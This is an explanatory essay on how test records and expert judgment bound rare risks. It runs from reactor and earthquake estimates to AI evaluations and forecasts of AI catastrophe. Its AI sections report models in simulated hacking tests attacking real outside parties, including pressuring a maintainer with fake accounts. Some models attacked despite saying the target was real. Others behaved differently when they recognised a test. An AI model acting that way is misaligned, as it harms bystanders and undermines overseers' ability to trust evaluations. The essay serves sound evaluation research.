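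Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* reports on 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and early 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting the experts by performance, a more rigorous procedure than weighting them equally, produced combined ranges that were both more accurate and more precise.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* analyses the same 33 studies. Performance weighting did better in all but one of them, but the comparison was biased in its favour because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. A real test would use the answers to the questions the experts were hired to address, but those answers rarely become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest.

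How analysts combine experts' estimates also affects the width of the result. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 10 and another's is 20 to 30. Averaging the ends gives 10 to 20, a range of values both experts consider unlikely. Combining the two distributions gives about 1 to 29, which preserves the disagreement. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) warn against averaging the ends. They also tested combinations against the true values. Compared with an equally weighted combination of the experts' medians, the median of an equally weighted combined distribution improved predictions by 29%, and weighting by performance improved them by 58%.

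A short test can still give the wrong impression of an expert's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten questions, there is a 7% chance that seven or fewer will contain the true answer. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer only 70% of the time, there is a 38% chance that eight or more of the ten will contain it.

### Hazard maps and recorded shaking

Earthquake hazard maps appeared to have the opposite fault, predicting more shaking than people had experienced. Researchers need a long record to check a map. *Using historical intensity data to assess hazard map performance in California* describes 46,502 observations from 62 California earthquakes over about 160 years. Some of the observations come from archives and oral histories.

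Suppose a map shows the level of shaking that each place should exceed once in 475 years on average. The survival formula used for Yucca Mountain's balanced rocks implies that about 29% of places should have exceeded their mapped level in 160 years. A much smaller share would suggest that the mapped levels are too high. But one large earthquake shakes many places at once, so the result depends heavily on whether the period happened to be quiet.

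Salditch and Stein (2021), in *Do PSHA maps overpredict or are there shaking deficits in the historic record?*, found that California's seismic hazard map overpredicted the historical shaking. Because maps of Italy, Japan and Nepal did too, Salditch and Stein thought that hazard estimates might often be too high. But they also considered that the historical observations might be biased low, or that the period might have been unusually quiet.

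Three years later, in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024) added France to the list and found that much of the apparent overprediction came from the equations used to convert between ground motion and intensity. Researchers need these equations because hazard models predict the acceleration or velocity of the ground, while historical records describe what people felt and what fell down, which researchers summarise as an intensity on a numbered scale. If one step of intensity corresponds to a doubling of acceleration, a conversion that is wrong by only half a step makes an accurate map look about 40% too high.

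At a conference that month, Salditch, Stein and colleagues reported no evidence of a systematic problem with hazard mapping (*Why Seismic Hazard Models Appear to Overpredict Historical Shaking Observations*, 2024). Individual maps can still be wrong in either direction. The Yucca Mountain study shows that a very careful assessment can come out too high, and the hazard maps show that a check on an assessment can be wrong in the same way.

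Longer records help, but they also need conversion. In *Validation of seismic hazard curves using a calibrated 14 ka lacustrine record*, researchers in Austria tested hazard curves against 14,000 years of lake sediment. They note that converting between acceleration and intensity adds uncertainty they could hardly quantify. The best-calibrated part of their record implies moderate shaking about once in 160 years. Even a record this long could contain only one or two examples of the once-in-10,000-years shaking that matters for a nuclear plant.

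### The reactor estimates of 1975

Reactor accidents are so rare that the historical record can rule out some claims about their probability but settle very little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was a pioneering attempt to calculate that probability. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people who worked on it for three years. They put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and gave their accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. For core melts, this implies a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. They thought they were unlikely to have missed any accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

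The Commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the basic method but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The reviewers could not say by how much, or whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

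Lewis and colleagues had found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had often chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit, and had given no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, as operators did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. These choices biased the estimate upward. The team had also handled common-cause failures poorly, in which a single event such as a fire disables several safety systems at once, and this biased the estimate downward. Lewis and colleagues also criticised the thin data and some invented statistical methods, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed.

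Industry reviewers were more confident about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimates that the 1975 mean was most likely 12 times too high. But it agrees that the range was too narrow, and estimates that the error bars were 13 times too small.

In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a new study of five plants. Its third part, *Perspectives and Uses*, reports that for accidents that start inside the plant, the 95th percentile was between 10 and 100 times the 5th, compared with 25 times in 1975. Some of the new ranges were therefore no wider, although analysts had included newly discovered types of failure and calculated the risks from fires and earthquakes separately. They also warned readers to treat any figure below 1 in 100,000 with caution, because the study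 might have left out some events.

Both studies covered the Surry plant in Virginia. By 1990, analysts had learned that seals on the reactor's coolant pumps could fail, which raised their estimate of how often small leaks start tenfold. But the plant had also connected the emergency systems of its two reactors so that each could back up the other. The median estimate for core damage fell, though the old and new ranges overlap.

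### What the accident record can test

The US record neither confirms nor refutes the 1975 range. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, count one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this record alone, they calculate a 90% range for the accident rate of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's whole range fits inside it. The chance of at least one accident in that time was 17% if his central estimate was right, and 62% if the top of his range was right. The number of accidents therefore cannot establish Lewis and colleagues' verdict, which rests on the flaws they found in the analysis.

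The worldwide record looks worse for the study. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years. Rasmussen's central estimate implies fewer than one. The top of his range implies about four, and a 4% chance of eight or more. But three of the eight happened at Fukushima because of one tsunami. Counting them as one accident leaves six, and the chance of at least six, again at the top of his range, is 19%. The list also includes accidents at Chernobyl and at two French gas-cooled reactors, which Rasmussen's team did not cover because it studied other reactor types.

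The record is much stronger evidence against extremely low estimates. One claimed accident rate, for a Russian-designed reactor in India, was 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of even one accident in the world's operating history would have been about 1 in 650. Raju found that such a low rate was practically impossible to reconcile with the record, even if safety had improved exponentially over time.

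Siu and colleagues object to pooling reactors in this way because designs and sites differ. In current models, some American plants have more than ten times the risk of others. Plants have also changed after each major accident. These differences are a good reason not to use the worldwide average for a particular plant, but they are weaker support for a tiny estimate for a new design, which has no operating history and so no accident record in its favour.

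The average estimate for American plants is now about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the same as in 1975. Siu and colleagues call the match largely a coincidence, because the new figure includes fires and earthquakes, which the old one did not quantify. The newer plant analyses also typically give no numerical range, so there is none to check against later outcomes.

Outcomes test the parts of a reactor model better than they test the whole. Pumps and valves fail often enough to count, and the failure rates analysts have used generally agree with operating data. When experts had to judge how often the events that can start an accident occur, some of their early estimates were higher than later statistics showed.

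Testing the whole model takes far longer. Showing with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would take about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, or 75 years for a fleet of 400 reactors. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take the same fleet 7,500 years.

Good data on the parts cannot fill that gap, because the parts may not fail independently. Raju describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric multiplied three yearly failure chances of 1 in 100 to get a catastrophe rate of one in a million. Engineers could check each 1 in 100 figure within a few decades. But if a flood disables all three systems once in 10,000 years, the true rate is about 100 times higher than the calculated one, and counting separate failures would never reveal the difference. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each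 had independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing that year, the chance of losing exactly 12 would have been about 1 in 85 billion.

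## What tests of AI systems can narrow and what they leave open

AI researchers can run a model thousands of times and count its failures, while reactor engineers may wait decades for evidence about a rare accident. These tests can measure a failure rate precisely under the conditions the researchers chose. They are weaker evidence about harder tasks, new conditions, or how a model behaves when it has no sign that it is being tested.

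### How much a clean record shows

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI models in simulated hacking exercises would attack parties outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 delivered no attacks in 300 runs. A model that delivers an attack in one of every 200 runs on average would still have a 22% chance of delivering none in 300.

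If runs are independent, the survival formula used for Yucca Mountain's balanced rocks gives the chance of n clean runs as (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure rate. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all 300 test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, so "0%" should be reported as "0 to 1%". To support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 runs with no failures, or about 474,000 with one failure.

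In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing that software meets this standard takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years of testing with 10,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli argued that combining several less reliable programs runs into the same problem as combining reactor parts, since testing whether they fail independently is just as hard. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running another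 1,000 without failure.

AI test runs are often not independent either. Opus 5.5's 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, shows how much repeated attempts can resemble each other. On software tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. If a model always did the same thing in a given scenario, the second and third attempts would add nothing, and Opus 5.5's record would amount to 100 clean runs, with an upper bound of 3%. For cases in between, statisticians often use this approximation, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them:

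effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as 150 independent runs and the bound is 2%. UK AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical method that accounts for this kind of grouping. It has also published a tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

The bound also depends on testers noticing every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and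 no others as severe.

### Tests that may not represent real use

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a set of tests does not represent real use, and that if it doesn't, the model will fail 10% of the time in real use. This adds 0.05 × 10% = 0.5 percentage points to the expected failure rate. Running the tests more times without a failure does not reduce that amount, because the model would pass them whether or not they represent real use. The calculation for a flawed argument has the same form.

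| Clean runs | Expected failure rate if the tests are representative | Expected failure rate overall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.81% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.53% |
| 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.50% |

(The table treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing.)

An upper bound is a poor way to report such a result. After 300,000 runs without a failure, an analyst who sees a 4.9% chance that the tests are unrepresentative would publish a 95% upper bound of about 0.002%, while one who sees a 5.1% chance would publish a bound of 10%. Their expected failure rates are nearly the same, so it is safer to state the doubt about whether the tests are representative separately.

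Checking a few cases from real use can help more than running a huge number of extra tests. If the model failed in 10% of real cases, a random sample of 30 would have only a 4% chance of containing no failures. Finding no failures in such a sample, after careful checking, would therefore cut the chance that the tests are misleading from 5% to about 0.2%, and the expected failure rate to about 0.02%. This works only while real use stays the same, and only for failures that are common in it.

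What counts as a trial can change a rate enormously. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by 481 million transcripts gives about 1 in 120 million. But Anthropic's first pass flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts for signs of internet access, and a model without internet access can't break into an outside system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 1 in 5, in AISI's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5. In that test, internet access was on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The two figures cover different models and somewhat different behaviour, so one can't be used to correct the other. A developer who quoted only the smaller figure would be accurate but would tell readers little about how a capable model behaves when it has internet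 access and a hard task.

Capability scores raise the same problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Adding benchmark questions would have made those models' index scores more precise, but it would not have revealed this shortfall.

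### When models outgrow the tasks

METR's time horizons show what happens to a range when the tests become too easy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original paper, published in 2025, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR hires skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model:

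P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its tasks and attempts and refits the curve to each. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, which would put the top of the interval at about four times the bottom.

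In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals, which is mildly reassuring, although the two suites share many tasks. A month later, METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that even the larger suite was nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of its tasks.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, was much wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, and most of the extra width is above the central estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the task suite being nearly saturated and having too few very long tasks, many of which have guessed completion times. In May, METR added an early version of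 Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were saying in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The formula shows why the top of the interval moves first. Suppose β is 0.6 and the longest tasks in the suite take a person about 20 hours. A model with a 60-hour time horizon would complete 66% of those tasks, and one with a 120-hour horizon would complete 75%. On ten such tasks, doubling the horizon raises the expected score from 6.6 to 7.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. Failures on shorter tasks still rule out a horizon of 1,000 hours, but they barely help distinguish 60 hours from 120.

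Analysis choices also matter more at the edge of the suite. METR's note tries several on Opus 4.6 and other recent models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only the tasks METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 7.2 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
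| Correct for errors in the human times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, and possibly by anything from 0 to 60% |

The first change has such a large effect mainly because Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a handful of public machine-learning tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. The second change lowers a model's score even though it gives the model extra successes. When a model occasionally fails at something very easy, the fitted curve slopes more gently and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter length, though the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time nearly doubles.

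METR concludes that reasonable changes to its analysis mostly leave the estimate inside the published interval, and that the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the changes it tried lower the estimate, while the interval extends mainly upwards. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis by a blogger, found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. This more careful analysis therefore widened the range, though much less than saturation had.

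ErnestScribbler also found that the rate of progress is more certain than any model's horizon. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. But the doubling time could be wrong if the error grows with the length of the task. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

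Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A narrow confidence interval around a time horizon doesn't account for this uncertainty about what the number means.

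### Right once and right every time

A high average score can also hide unreliability. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They wrote 544 questions in families of four closely related versions and gave them to 18 models. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and related versions, those five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%.

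Part of the drop follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and a hundred in a row only 5% of the time. If its errors always fell on the same questions, its consistent score would stay near 97%, and users could learn which questions to avoid. But each of the top five models solved every family at least once, so their failures were lapses in things they could do, and users would find such lapses hard to predict.

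The 97% and 86% figures measure different things, so the gap between them isn't a statistical range. Someone who can check each answer and ask again may care about the higher figure. The lower one is more relevant to an unattended automated process, and even that may be too high if the process has many steps.

Neither number estimates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd to a person. This selection makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions. Reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The exam leaves out tools and tasks with many steps, so it can't show whether such errors would add up or get corrected in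 longer work.

### The effect of the set-up

A test measures a model together with its instructions, its tools and its computing budget. Before an evaluation, METR tries different supporting software on a small set of tasks and fixes faults that would make a capable model fail. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough budget to finish. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changed how capable models appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

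For example, in the hacking exercises, Opus 4.8 delivered an attack in 8% of its 200 runs, but in 153 of them it filled its working memory of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) before using all its turns. Järviniemi and colleagues think its success rate could have been higher in longer tests. The 95% upper bound on the measured rate is about 12% if we count only sampling error, but this bound applies only to runs that stop where these did.

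Inadequate tools and budgets usually make a model look less capable than it is, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence of inability than a successful one is of ability. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, and METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a score. An evaluator who gives models larger budgets and also removes successes achieved by cheating could therefore raise or lower the estimate.

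A test's result can also depend on its wording. During UK AISI's July test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed this moment with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model received, inserting up to 16 hints or statements that the target was a real person outside the exercise.

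After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the 95% range for that rate is about 3% to 31%. An evaluator who only questioned the model would have concluded that it understood the limits, and would have missed that it attacked anyway.

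Five other models also attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked instead whether the software's maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in only three of the six. Sampling error in the answers does not capture how much the result depends on the question.

### Models that recognise a test

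A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use, and this can make the measured failure rate too low or too high. If it behaves well because it recognises that its conduct is being tested, the rate will be too low. If it concludes that the people and computers around it are imaginary, it may do things it would not do to real ones, which would make the rate too high.

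The larger AISI exercise shows signs of both. Each of its 100 scenarios gave models a hacking challenge with a defined target and the chance to attack someone else. The bounds in this table treat the runs as independent.

| Model | Runs | Delivered an attack | 95% upper bound | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 64% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 37% | Out of scope or harmful |
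| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 12% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 9% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 2% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 1.6% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | 0.6% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. But they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

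A variation on the zero-failure bound shows how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share r of its runs and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining runs are evidence about how it behaves otherwise, so the upper bound for unrecognised situations is:

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r))

If a model recognised the test in 90% of 300 clean runs, only 30 runs would count, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1% to nearly 10%. If it recognised the test every time, the runs would provide no bound.

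Researchers cannot measure r well. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour, so the 2% figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

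UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before its public release, the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. In 89% of its runs, however, it correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people, though the attacks still broke its instructions.

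Such results should not be dismissed as play-acting, because if a model sometimes mistakes reality for a simulation, its behaviour in simulations is evidence about what it might do in reality. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as a "persona" in the exercise and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its arguments that the person was fake were often invalid. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the project's maintainer was an AI. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was fake. According to a figure they cite from OpenAI, its models reasoned that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from actual use.

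### What further testing would settle

Sampling error is the easiest uncertainty to reduce because doing so takes only more runs, preferably on new scenarios. Doubling Opus 5.5's attempts at the same 100 scenarios might barely lower the upper bound, but one attempt at each of 600 scenarios would cut it to 0.5% if all the attempts were clean and independent.

Harder tasks would narrow METR's intervals again, but they would take a lot of skilled work. Having three people complete each of twenty 100-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, about three years for one full-time employee, not counting failed attempts. Models might also improve until those tasks were too easy. METR says that measuring the length of task at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

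Repeating the same kind of test does not stop models from recognizing that they are being tested. More realistic simulations might, and AISI is working on them, but each new model may be better at spotting the remaining differences from real use. Tests on the real internet are more realistic but also more dangerous, as the July incident showed.

Tests are even less able to cover future conditions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both attacked in 0% of runs in AISI's exercise, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. It might attack if the target were easier or its tools were better. The two later OpenAI models in the exercise attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may explain part of the increase. Testers can try easier targets now, but they can't run today's model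 with tools that don't exist yet, or measure a future model by testing its predecessor.

Testing also gives no rate for behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. AISI designed its July evaluation to measure hacking ability. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI learned of the attacks after its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. It then built the 100 scenarios that produced the rates above.

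## Expert forecasts and quantitative models of AI risk

Researchers can learn little about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe from tests of today's AI systems alone, because the likelihood also depends on how people use AI, what future systems can do, and how well society responds. To estimate the risk, they have also questioned experts in a structured way and built mathematical models. So far, this work has done more to show where people disagree than to narrow the range of their estimates.

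### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had good track records on other subjects, and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's answers.

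The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not change either group's forecasts much. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if participants were looking for support for their existing beliefs. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events could soon prove them wrong. However, people who already know the main arguments have little to learn from hearing them again, so the lack of change does not prove bias.

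By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four questions about AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
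| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. If the four outcomes were unrelated, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four largely reflect the same fact, that AI improved quickly, so the combined evidence is probably only a little stronger than a single ratio of between 2 and 4. Someone who correctly predicts the speed of progress can also still be wrong about the danger.

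Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about green technology, so they had not underestimated technology in general. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so the scores do not show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate.

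### Debate between the most worried and the least worried

The institute then brought together people with more extreme views for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. At the start, the median estimated chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the "concerned" group and 0.1% among the "skeptics". By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still about 170 times the skeptics', down from 250 times.

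The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might change their minds. They forecast that the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow their 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point. In 2025 the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle that refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

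According to Lohn, the concerned group was persuaded by the argument that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. More data about current AI systems may do little to settle a disagreement about how far to trust such arguments.

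Newer surveys follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as the public. About half of the variance in its pooled expert forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the experts all agreed on a best estimate but each remained as uncertain as before, the variance would halve, but the range would narrow by only about 29%, because its width is proportional to the square root of the variance.

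The panel's forecasts are also easy to misread. In one question, panellists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities that those descriptions would come true, and corrected this after readers objected. Someone who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The panel's three-year run should eventually yield accuracy scores, but like the tournament's scores, they will cover near-term questions.

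### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. One tournament question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) exists. Only five AI specialists answered. They gave a 9% chance of this by 2030 and superforecasters gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For 2100 the figures were proportionally much closer, at 87% and about 75%, so the groups disagreed more about the date than about whether it would happen this century.

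The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier, but the group felt somewhat more confident because its model and evidence had improved.

Surprising evidence can also justify a large revision, so one large revision only weakly suggests that the earlier range was too narrow. A long run of revisions in the same direction would suggest it more strongly.

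A ten-year difference in when advanced AI arrives affects estimates of catastrophe by 2100 much less than it affects how long governments and companies have to prepare. Arrival in either 2030 or 2040 would leave decades before 2100 for something to go wrong.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Some researchers break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, hoping that the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 with six steps, which Bates (2022) adapted in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Respondents estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

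| Step, once advanced AI exists | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

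The product is 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied them. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. The geometric mean of the results, which is the average calculated on a logarithmic scale, was 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk was nearly ten times lower than most experts thought.

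That conclusion does not follow from the simulations. The chance of a single event is the ordinary average of its possible probabilities, not the geometric mean. When the steps are sampled independently, this average is the product of the steps' averages, or about 18.7%. Bates accepts that the ordinary average is much higher and puts more weight on the shape of the distribution, which suggests that learning whether the risk is very high or very low would be valuable.

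But the shape depends on treating the answers to different steps as unrelated. Suppose there are only two steps, and half the respondents give 90% for both while the other half give 10% for both.

| Method | Possible results | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Results below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix answers from different people | 81%, 9%, 9%, 1% | 25% | 9% | 75% |
| Keep each person's answers together | 81%, 1% | 41% | 9% | 50% |

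Mixing the answers creates combinations that no respondent believes. Here, it lowers the average risk and exaggerates the share of low-risk results, although the geometric mean stays the same. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" to this kind of correlation between answers. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%, somewhat above 18.7%. Correlated answers or ambiguous questions could explain the difference.

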